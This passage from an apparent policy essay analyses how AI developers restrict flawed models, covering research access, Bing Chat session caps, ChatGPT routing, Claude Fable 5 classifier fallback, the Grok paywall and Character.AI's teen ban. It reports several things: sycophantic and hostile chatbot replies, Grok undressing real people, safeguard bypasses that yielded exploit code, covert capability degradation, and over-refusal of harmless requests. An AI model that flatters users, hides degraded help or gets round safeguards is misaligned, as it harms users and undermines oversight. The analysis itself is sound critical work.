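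A developer can cancel a leaked API key but cannot recall a leaked copy of the weights. An approved user can also leak the model more slowly, by collecting enough of its answers to train another model to imitate it. Usage limits can make this harder, but they also hinder large experiments.

Favoritism is the more serious objection when a model was withdrawn because of a flaw, since the developer decides who may investigate its own failure. It can turn down critics without explanation. Researchers who need their access renewed may soften what they publish, even if nobody asks them to. Dong and colleagues note that others have proposed legal protection and special access for vetted researchers, but that models without safety filters remain available only to large corporations. OpenAI's 2026 program for academics began at some of the best-known institutions, including the Institute for Advanced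 Study and France's École normale supérieure, although OpenAI plans to extend it more widely.

These objections justify running a program carefully and taking some decisions away from the developer, but they are weak reasons for having no program, because then only the developer could study what went wrong.

### Terms for a research program

Before anyone applies, the developer should state how long access will last. A term of three years after the public shutdown would be reasonable. At the median interval in the biomedical study, that would give other researchers about four and a half years from publication to check a result. The developer could extend the term, but should end it early only for a published reason such as a serious security problem.

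Preserving the weights is not enough to recreate what users experienced. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, for example, may have made GPT-4o behave worse in the app than in later tests. A developer that withdraws a model from an app should also preserve the system prompt, the memory feature, the filters and the settings that controlled how the model generated answers. The developer should keep the snapshot that caused the trouble, even if it was in service for only a few days, and the snapshots before and after it for comparison.

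A researcher's level of access should depend on the model's flaw. For sycophancy, API access with an identity check is enough for most projects, and the developer can approve them quickly. Researchers who study a model's internals, or any model with dangerous abilities or signs of deception, should work on machines the developer controls, with outside connections switched off. In both cases, the contract should forbid offering the model to the public. Any experiment in which volunteers talk to the model should have approval from an ethics board, since those volunteers face the same flaw as the original users.

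An outside panel should hear appeals from rejected applicants and from people whose access the developer has withdrawn. The developer could set a 30-day deadline for decisions and publish how many applications it received and approved, including those from people without a university post. It may reasonably ask to see a paper before publication if the work reveals a way to attack current models, but it should be able to delay publication only for a limited time and should have no power to block it.

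Researchers should plan from the start for the program to end. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models included an exact snapshot. They want authors to report which version they used, how they accessed it, when it will be retired, and what others can do after that date, such as using saved outputs or repeating the work on a named open model. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend starting with open models for work that must stay repeatable for a long time. That advice suits a hospital choosing a tool to summarize records, but not someone studying why GPT-4o flattered people, who needs GPT-4o itself.

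## Limiting features, conversation length or who may use them

A developer can also leave a model in general service and restrict only the part that does harm. Such limits are less disruptive than retirement and can remove most of the harm if they address its cause, though some of the best-known ones did not address it.

### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on an OpenAI model, and within days some conversations had gone badly wrong. When one user said after several questions that they were a journalist, the reply described the chatbot as "betrayed and angry", according to Prakash (2023). *Bing Unbound* recounts other replies that declared love for a New York Times reporter and insisted that his marriage was unhappy.

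Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft's explanations were that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone.

On Friday, February 17, Microsoft limited Bing chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context. Microsoft expected little disruption because the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

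Within days, users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the daily limit to 60 turns and then, on February 24, to 100. On March 8 it allowed 10 turns per session and 120 per day, according to Digital Trends. By the end of March the limits were 20 per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

The first limit was a third of the conversation length at which Microsoft had seen trouble. The March limit was above that length, so by then Microsoft was probably relying on other improvements to control the chatbot's tone. It's hard to say how well the cap worked, since Microsoft's posts don't include the rate of bad replies before or after it. Microsoft described the original problem as "a handful of cases" and said its internal tests would not typically have found them.

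### Why shorter conversations help with only some flaws

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If those replies affirm a user's belief that their friends are plotting, the most likely continuation is to affirm it again. Clearing the context removes the earlier replies, so they no longer influence the next one.

Suppose someone takes 50 turns in a day, and the expected harm of each reply is proportional to its place in the conversation. A single session then causes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units of harm. Splitting the same 50 turns into ten sessions of five causes 10 × 15 = 150 units, or 88% less. If every reply carries the same risk, splitting them makes no difference, and a cap on session length helps only if people talk less. Gemma's invented accusation against Senator Blackburn answered a single question, so no session limit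 would have prevented it.

GPT-4o's answers tended to get worse over a long conversation, but in one of Keeman and Keeman's scenarios its crisis detection dropped as early as the second turn, before even Bing's first limit would have ended the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken over a long exchange. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The app suggests a break during very long sessions, which may shorten the conversation, but a user who returns to the same chat finds the context intact.

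A session limit is also weaker in a product with memory. Bing's cap worked by making the model start afresh, but ChatGPT can carry details from one conversation into the next. And even without memory, a user with a false belief can state it again in a new conversation.

Short sessions can even make it harder to notice that a person is in danger. Someone may mention suicide in one chat and ask a seemingly innocent question in another. OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries", brief factual notes that carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones for a limited time. A developer that caps conversation length in a companion app would need something similar to keep a record of a crisis when it clears the context to remove accumulated flattery. It would also need a plan for users who reach the limit during a crisis. Passing them to a safer model or a helpline would be better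 than prompting them to choose a new topic.

### Routing conversations away from GPT-4o

While GPT-4o was on ChatGPT's legacy menu, OpenAI began moving some conversations away from it. The company announced the plan on September 2, 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. When its system detected signs of acute distress, for example, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI's tests had shown that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

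By late September the company was testing a router that applied to more kinds of conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder noted went well beyond acute distress. The system routed each message separately, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

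Routing suits a sycophantic model in principle, because it leaves the recipes and spreadsheets alone and moves the conversations in which flattery does most damage. How much harm it removes depends on detection. If the router catches a share c of the harm, and r is again the replacement's relative harm rate, the remaining harm is

1 − c(1 − r)

With invented values of 80% for c and one-third for r, 47% of the harm remains, compared with 33% if everyone moves to the new model. As long as the replacement is safer, routing to it removes less harm than full retirement, unless the router catches everything, in which case they remove the same amount. Routing does let people keep using the old model for other requests.

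OpenAI does not appear to have published the router's error rates. In August, it had admitted that its classifiers, the automated systems that screen content, sometimes underestimated how severe content was and failed to block it. That admission concerned blocking, but routing requires the same kind of judgment. OpenAI also described a danger that ChatGPT might not recognize, in which a user who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. A system that checks for distress could easily miss someone so cheerful, and a flattering model could seriously harm this user.

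False alarms are hard to avoid when the target is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal intent. Among 100,000 users, a router that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so nearly nine in ten of those it moved would not have been at risk. OpenAI also chose to include emotional topics in general, which made switches more common, though these were not errors by the company's own definition.

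Users objected to the loss of control and to how little OpenAI told them. They could not turn the routing off or clearly tell when a switch had happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One user called the model picker "UI theater". When OpenAI later invited questions from users, the thread drew more than 1,200 comments, and most of the replies were sharply critical, The Decoder reported. People who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 complained of getting replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini" when they had only been venting.

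OpenAI later began labeling some of the replies. A user in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) quotes the company's description of a note reading "Used GPT-5", with an explanation that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that handle them with extra care. The label does not satisfy users who wanted GPT-4o, but it stops them from blaming or praising GPT-4o for answers another model wrote.

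### Claude Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic has used routing in Claude Fable 5 since releasing the model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was more capable than anything the company had made generally available, and the routing was a precaution against attackers exploiting its skill in hacking and biology, rather than a correction. It has still produced far better evidence on routing than ChatGPT's has.

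Classifiers checked every request. If they flagged one as involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (the mass collection of a model's answers to train a competitor), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests and reported that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received the same model without the hacking restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

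In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when nobody tried to evade the safeguards. In a harder test, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Most of the tasks were simple, and at launch Anthropic had not seen an attack succeed on more realistic ones.

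Within days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to withhold the model from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so a restriction on some users led it to cut off everyone until July 1.

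Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had given attackers almost nothing new, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A useful way to weigh a missed case is by how much the answer adds to what an attacker could already get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

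Outside testers ran into false alarms constantly. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their figures:

| Test | How often the safeguards stepped in |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

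These rates are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, since most people rarely ask about the blocked subjects. But an average over all users doesn't show how often biologists are affected. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 could answer in its place and 56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure.

Some alarms had nothing to do with the subject. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. He called the switch silent. Anthropic had promised to inform users, but its programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the change in a separate log rather than in the answer.

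A worse dispute over disclosure arose because Anthropic meant Fable 5 to give deliberately weakened help with advanced AI development without telling the user. The company disclosed this in the 319-page system card, the technical document published with the model, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers who usually disagree about Anthropic's approach to safety objected together, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called it "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologized within about a day and promised to make the restriction visible.

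Hiding a restriction harms honest users much more than it hinders attackers, although a visible block does show an attacker where the boundary lies. Users who know that a weaker model has answered can rephrase the request, appeal or check the result more carefully. If they aren't told, they may build on a degraded answer, and they have reason to doubt every later answer too.

Anthropic relaxed the safeguards over the summer. On August 7 it introduced a narrower biology classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, and retrained it. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect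 roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity with the new models Anthropic released around the beginning of September.

The current rules also give users more control than ChatGPT's router did. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a notice at each switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user changes back. Users can turn off automatic switching. This doesn't lift the restriction, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation so the user can decide what to do next. There are still drawbacks for users. The classifiers also read files, search results and memory, so material the user never typed can trigger them, and Anthropic charges for some of the requests it blocks.

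### Grok's paywall

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's picture, tag Grok and ask it to put the person in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) examined 50,000 posts asking Grok for images of any kind, and 20,000 of the resulting images. It found that 95% of the posts were replies to other people's posts, and that about 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be under 18.

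Grok produced far more sexualized images after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted over the next nine days, or 1.8 million, sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children and estimated 65%, or just over three million. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is extrapolated from 101 found in a random sample of 20,000 images.

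On January 8 or 9, depending on the report, X began telling people who asked Grok for an image that they needed a paid subscription. Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images, but gave no count for the days that followed. The published figures before and after the change do not measure quite the same thing:

| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine days before December 31 | Images posted by Grok on X | 311,762 |
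| December 31 to January 8 | Images posted by Grok on X | More than 4.4 million |
| December 25 to January 1 | Share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| January 13 and 14 | Share of images showing people in minimal clothing | Below 10% |

The paywall probably doesn't explain the fall in the share. Charging for a feature reduces how many images people make, but there is no obvious reason for subscribers to ask for bikinis so much less often than everyone else. AI Forensics took the drop as a sign that X had added other safeguards. If so, some were probably in place before X announced its stricter limits on January 14.

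The paywall did not change what Grok would do for paying users. Anyone who paid $8 a month could still tag it under photographs of strangers, as 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* pointed out. People who refused to pay could still edit pictures through X's desktop site or by pressing on an image in its app, according to Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*. The separate Grok app also remained free, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported. These routes kept the results out of the public feed, which spared some victims public humiliation, but users could still save and share the pictures.

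The best argument for the paywall is that payment creates a record. Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* describes this as an opportunity to track offenders, but it also describes the outrage at a company that seemed to be selling the ability to degrade people. However, payment records only deter people who expect someone to check them, and the abuser's payment does not help the person in the photograph.

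Regulators were not satisfied. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations, and the European Commission had called the images illegal, according to The News. On January 14 X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also said it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal. Ofcom, the British media regulator, welcomed this but continued its investigation, according to TechSpot.

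The stricter limit addressed the cause of the harm, but only on X. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to produce sexual content in private. Desmarais (2026) reported that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it analyzed in mid-January. This shows that xAI had set different rules for the same tool in different channels, so a determined user could avoid the stricter limit by opening another app. The finding does not show how many of the people depicted were real, and a picture of an invented adult does not harm anyone in the same way.

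### Gemini's images of people

Google also made payment part of how it repaired an image generator, but in a different order. In February 2024, its Gemini chatbot produced historically false pictures of people, including Nazi-era German soldiers of various ethnicities. Google had tuned the tool to show diverse people without allowing enough for requests where that was plainly wrong. On February 22, Google paused the generation of all images of people for both paying and non-paying users.

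About six months later, Google began to restore the feature with a new image model, Imagen 3. Subscribers and business customers writing in English got it first. Google still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depiction of minors.

xAI let Grok's subscribers keep a harmful feature while it worked on it, whereas Google withdrew, rebuilt and restricted Gemini's feature before offering it to subscribers. Starting with this smaller group limited the damage that remaining errors could do. Google went six months without the feature even though its pictures, while embarrassing and offensive, did not undress anyone. A company whose tool is harming identifiable people has a much stronger reason to pause the tool before selling access to it.

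### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat, its main feature, for users under 18 by November 25. Parents had sued the company over harm to their children, among them the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. Until the ban took effect, the company would limit users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. They could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

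The gradual reduction was sensible because it gave users who might be attached to a character, and their parents, some weeks to prepare. It also shows how to combine an age limit with a limit on features. A character in a story with a fixed structure has fewer chances to become a teenager's closest confidant than one in a conversation that never has to end.

The ban works only as well as the company can identify users under 18. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation system with outside tools, including those of the identity-checking company Persona. A teenager who registers with an adult's birth date keeps full access until one of these systems flags the account, and a strict system will shut out some adults or make them prove their age. There is little public evidence on how many minors evaded the ban, moved to another companion app or fared better without the chats. It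 would be useful to know how many self-declared adults the company later identified as minors, and how many of those regained access. The number of accounts removed would be less useful and would not settle these questions.

Age is still a far better criterion than payment for restricting a model that encourages dependence, because young people as a group need more protection. But the age limit did not make the characters safer for an isolated 19-year-old. It prevented only the app's harm to minors, and total harm fell by less if those minors moved to a worse app.

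### Which limits acted on the cause

One way to judge a restriction is to check whether a person who still has access and behaves as before gets the same harmful result. If so, the developer has reduced only the number of users.

| Restriction | Result for someone who still has access | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's session limit | The conversation ends before the fault usually builds up | The cause |
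| Routing in ChatGPT | A different model answers when the router detects a sensitive message | The cause, except in missed cases |
| Claude Fable 5's classifiers | A weaker model answers, or nobody does | The cause, except in missed cases |
| Grok's January paywall | The same image | The number of users |
| X's later limit on images of real people | A refusal from Grok's account, but not always from its app or website | The cause, in one channel |
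| Google's pause on Gemini images of people | No image | The cause |
| Character.AI's age limit | The same open-ended chat, for adults | The number of users, chosen by vulnerability |

The only real advantage of limiting who can use a feature is speed. X could switch on a paywall while it was still working out how to recognize a request to undress someone. But a company that can restrict a feature for most people overnight can usually switch it off for everyone just as fast, as Google did. A paywall makes sense as an emergency measure only when the paying users need the feature for something important and are unlikely to misuse it, and people tagging Grok under strangers' photographs met neither condition.

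Limits that target the cause of a flaw need more maintenance. Microsoft had to keep adjusting its cap as the chatbot improved, and Anthropic had to tighten one classifier and loosen another within two months. A developer that uses such limits should publish how often its safeguards fail to trigger, how often they trigger wrongly and which channels they cover, because a restriction that works well in one app can leave the same model unprotected in another.

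## Judging whether a restriction serves safety or revenue

When X limited Grok's public image generation to subscribers, the number of abusive pictures fell and people gained a new reason to pay. Outsiders can't tell which result the company wanted, and it may well have wanted both. Other partial retirements are just as ambiguous, because colleagues who agree on a restriction can have different reasons for it, and the company need not make them all public.

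The motive matters less than the effect on users, but knowing it helps predict what the developer will do next. A company that keeps a flawed model for the income will probably keep it as long as it makes money, while one that is giving users time to leave should be willing to announce when it will end access.

### Five questions about the terms

The terms of a restriction are usually public even when the reasons for it aren't. An outsider can ask:

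- Does the restriction target the flaw?
- Do the people most at risk lose access?
- Does the remaining access have an end date?
- Does the developer monitor the results and publish them?
- Would the same terms make sense if the model had no flaw?

A restriction can leave much of the harm in place if it doesn't address the model's flaw, or if it limits access by something irrelevant, such as people's ability to pay.

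Offering an old model with no end date lets the developer wait to see how popular it remains. When Sam Altman restored GPT-4o for subscribers in August 2025, he wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage as we think about how long to offer legacy models for", in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Usage is an odd criterion for deciding how long to keep a sycophantic model, because heavier use means more harm.

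A developer that wants to reduce harm also needs to check whether it has. OpenAI published the share of users who still chose GPT-4o, but nothing about how those users were doing. The omission is only weak evidence of indifference, since a company facing lawsuits has legal reasons to keep such figures private.

Comparing a flawed model's terms with a sound model's is probably the most informative test, because outsiders can often do it. OpenAI put o3 and GPT-4.5 on the same kind of menu as GPT-4o, though neither was notorious for flattery. If a company treats a flawed model exactly like a sound one, the flaw probably did not shape the terms. That doesn't prove that revenue shaped them, because the company may have followed its usual procedure.

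The form of a restriction is another clue to its purpose. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 changes that altered or ended people's relationships with AI companions, and recorded the reasons that companies gave or journalists reported. All five changes that narrowed what people could say or do had safety or regulatory reasons. Five of the seven that reduced how much people could chat, or how much of their history they could see, had commercial reasons. Outright withdrawals were split about evenly between the two kinds of reason. The count would misclassify any cost cut that a company passed off as a safety measure, so it justifies little more than looking harder at usage caps.

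### What it costs to keep an old model running

Anthropic explains that the cost of keeping models available "scales roughly linearly with each model we serve". Each model needs its own servers with its weights loaded, and those servers cost nearly as much when few people use them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* adds that old models tie up scarce hardware. A company can make more money by using that hardware for a new model. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22%, according to estimates that Wu cites.

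The most detailed public estimate of the cost comes from an analysis posted on LessWrong after Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 3. The analysis estimates that Anthropic would lose $120,000 to $170,000 in profit, apparently per month, for each group of servers reserved for researchers. It assumes that Opus 3 has about a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and needs 32 high-end chips, which together cost about $25,000 a month after a guessed discount of 50%. It also assumes that researchers would use the chips 25% of the time, because experiments come in bursts, while paying customers of a newer model would use them 70% of the time. The lost profit is what Anthropic would have earned from that additional use.

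A rough check reproduces the lower figure. In the analysis's example of a large experiment, a researcher pays $4,800 for 13 hours on one group of servers. At that rate, servers in constant use would bring in about $266,000 a month, and 45% of that is about $120,000. Researchers using the servers 25% of the time would pay about $66,000 a month, well above the $25,000 the servers cost. So research access could cover its direct costs and still earn Anthropic much less than a newer model would.

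The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic has not published the size of Opus 3 and the analysis modeled demand on a single heavy user's records. It also depends almost entirely on the assumed gap between 25% and 70%. If researchers kept the servers busy half the time, the loss would fall to between $53,000 and $76,000. Anthropic loses this profit only if it is short of servers and could have sold the extra capacity. The same analysis gives a larger figure, $200,000 to $400,000 a month for research access as a whole, but that figure is speculation by Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model, and deserves little weight.

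Anthropic also kept Opus 3 available to all paying subscribers, whom the calculation leaves out. Their extra messages would keep the servers busier but bring in no extra money, because subscribers pay a flat fee.

According to the analysis, Anthropic reviews researchers' projects to keep demand predictable, and a limit of about five requests a minute would let people explore the model without any review. If that's right, the application process looks like safety vetting but is mainly a way to manage server load.

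### How an unprofitable model can still pay

A company can recover what it loses on a model's servers if the model keeps enough customers subscribed. At $20 a month, 6,000 to 8,500 subscriptions bring in as much as the estimated loss on one group of servers. The break-even number is higher, because those subscribers also cost money to serve.

GPT-4o had far more users than that. If 800,000 subscribers chose it and one in ten would have canceled without it, keeping the model saved OpenAI $1.6 million a month in subscriptions. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many servers GPT-4o needed, so outsiders can't tell whether this covered the cost of running it. The company may also have valued ending a week of bad publicity, which this estimate doesn't include.

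Old models tend to keep some kinds of customers longer than others. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for API access to many companies' models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks. By the time its developer announced its retirement, typically after 11 months, it had a fortieth of its peak share. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the share it lost.

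In role-play, however, a model's share of use took seven months to halve, compared with nine weeks in programming. As a model ages, more of its remaining business therefore probably comes from people who talk to it as a character. If the model is sycophantic, these are some of the customers its developer should worry about most, and they are also the most likely to keep paying. The pattern in ChatGPT may differ, because OpenRouter's figures exclude developers' own apps and role-play isn't always companionship.

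### Cancellations after August 2025

Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked OpenAI's reversal to departing subscribers. There appears to be no public count of those who left. The available figures cover all subscribers and don't isolate the effect of GPT-4o.

Ordinary customer turnover is large. Card data in Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* shows that 89% of paying ChatGPT customers still paid after one quarter and 74% after three. ChatGPT was growing so fast that new customers would have hidden a sharp rise in departures. People spent about $2.5 billion in its mobile app in 2025, five times as much as in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Consumers Spent $2.5 Billion in ChatGPT Mobile App in 2025* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group, found that weekly user growth may have slowed slightly after August but could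 not tell whether that was noise.

Better data exists for the second removal, in February 2026. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to track American subscribers from the end of December 2025 to the end of June 2026. Of 40,857 people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude, 80.4% still had ChatGPT at the end, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who paid for both. Perhaps 1% or 2% of subscribers were choosing GPT-4o on a given day in January, so even if all of them had left, they would be only a small part of the 19.6% who did. To detect their departure, YipitData would have to know which model each person used.

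GPT-4o's return plausibly saved OpenAI a useful amount of money, but nobody outside the company can show it. Fortune (2026) reported that by December 2025, competition was so intense that Altman had declared a "code red" and told employees to concentrate on core products. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o two months later, which suggests that the money was not decisive. Either the model's remaining users were by then worth less to OpenAI than the servers needed to run it, or OpenAI removed it for a reason other than revenue.

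### Why developers hesitate to restrict a model

O'Brien and colleagues described four pressures that discourage a developer from restricting a dangerous model:

- Its reputation suffers when customers' applications break.
- It loses income during the interruption, and more if customers move to a competitor for good.
- Customers may have a legal claim if their contracts do not clearly allow the developer to withdraw the model.
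- A less cautious competitor can keep selling a similar model and pick up the business.

Freely downloadable models add to the problem because they may soon match a model the developer withdrew, making the developer's sacrifice look pointless. O'Brien and colleagues feared that such pressures would lead companies to set too high a threshold for acting, or to neglect the tools they need to act.

Partial retirement relieves most of these pressures because customers' software keeps working, subscribers keep paying and nobody has grounds to sue over a broken contract. Developers therefore have financial reasons to prefer it even when full retirement would be safer, and they will probably choose it more often than safety alone would justify.

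Some remedies would make stronger action cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues suggest offering customers a fallback model, explaining the reason for the restriction and giving refunds or service credits. They also want developers to plan together how to respond when one of them finds that a model is dangerous, so that the cautious company does not bear the cost alone. Governments could help with fiscal incentives or legal liability. A company that has arranged none of this in advance will find a full shutdown expensive and will be partly responsible for that expense.

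### The questions applied to five cases

| Case | Targets the flaw? | Do those most at risk lose access? | End date? | Results published? | Same terms for a sound model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o menu | No, though OpenAI later routed some sensitive messages elsewhere | No, unless they couldn't pay | None at first; 15 days' notice in the end | Share of users only; harm unknown | Yes |
| GPT-4o in the API | No | In part; users of companion apps kept it | For one version in February 2026, for the rest later | Amount of use and harm unknown | Yes |
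| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic cited no flaw | Unknown | None announced | Effect on users unknown | Yes |
| Grok paywall | No | No; those most at risk were the people in the photographs | Unknown; X announced stricter limits within a week | Not by xAI, but outsiders counted images | Yes |
| Character.AI's age limit | In part; it ended open-ended chat, but only for minors | Minors do if the age checks work; vulnerable adults don't | Yes, November 25, 2025 | Number of minors who evade it unknown | No |

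Claude Opus 3 is a useful comparison because Anthropic kept it for its merits. OpenAI kept GPT-4o, despite its record of flattery, on much the same terms, with access for any paying subscriber and no closing date. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* makes the critics' case that users got hooked on a free model and then had to pay $20 a month for it. The terms fit that account, but they also fit a hurried company choosing the simplest way to calm its customers, and nothing public rules out either explanation.

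The Grok paywall looks worse. Companies often charge for image generation because it is expensive to run, so X's terms would have made sense even if Grok had never been used to undress people in images. Haste may explain this restriction too, but X could have switched the feature off just as quickly.

Only Character.AI adopted terms that a company would be unlikely to choose for a sound product. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TechCrunch that earlier protections for teenagers had driven away much of its under-18 user base, and he expected the ban on chats for under-18 users to be just as unpopular. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that fewer than 10% of the company's roughly 20 million monthly users said they were minors, which limited the loss.

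Even so, the company did not act from concern alone. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* quoted Megan Garcia, whose son had died, as doubting that the company had acted "just because they're good corporate citizens". Garcia was probably right, but the ban could still protect children. Lawsuits had made it more expensive to keep minors on the service, so both safety and self-interest favored the ban.

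Enforcement is the weak point. TechCrunch reported that Character.AI planned to use facial recognition or identity documents when its other age checks failed. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's age restrictions as weakly enforced and easy to get around with a false age, though the paper's evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal. A company that loses money on every minor it excludes has a reason to check ages loosely, so an outside audit of the checks would be more useful than another statement of intent.

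### The case for a gradual exit

A commercial motive can lead to a good result. Suddenly removing a model may distress people, break services that businesses depend on and drive users to less safe products. If a paid legacy menu prevents these harms, the fact that it also makes money matters little to users.

There is some evidence that transition arrangements reduce distress. Do and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for signs of it in about seven million Reddit posts and comments written around 19 of their 30 events. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% and the odds of suicidal expression by about 11%, although the 95% interval for the second estimate just included zero. When the company offered no help with the transition, the increase in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger, with an interval from 7% to 108%.

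The same results also suggest how long a transition needs to last. The extra loneliness faded by about 3.8% a day, which would close the gap in about ten days. Individuals probably need longer, since the study tracked whole forums for only two weeks and some of the loneliest people may have stopped posting. The researchers counted refunds, conversation exports and continued access to an old model all as help, so the benefit may not have come from legacy menus. Still, their results support a transition of weeks better than the six months for which OpenAI kept GPT-4o on its menu.

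Restoring a model can also cause problems. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines Reddit posts about the end of relationships with AI companions. People who thought a change was reversible often got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who chose to end the relationship showed a greater sense of closure. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after protests and set no closing date, it gave users good reason to believe that any later removal would be reversible too. Character.AI's ban was final from the start. Some users called it "absolute hell", but Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider it a much-needed step that lacked support for the people it cut off.

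The better argument for delaying GPT-4o's removal is that its replacement may have been little safer until OpenAI's October update. This justifies keeping GPT-4o on the menu into the autumn, but it is a weaker defense of keeping it there in the winter.

### Where displaced users went

The claim that people leave for less safe products is only partly testable. Ordinary users do find it easy to switch. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people and found that only 17.6% had used just one AI assistant in the previous six months. Most of those who switched came from ChatGPT, and they spread out among its competitors.

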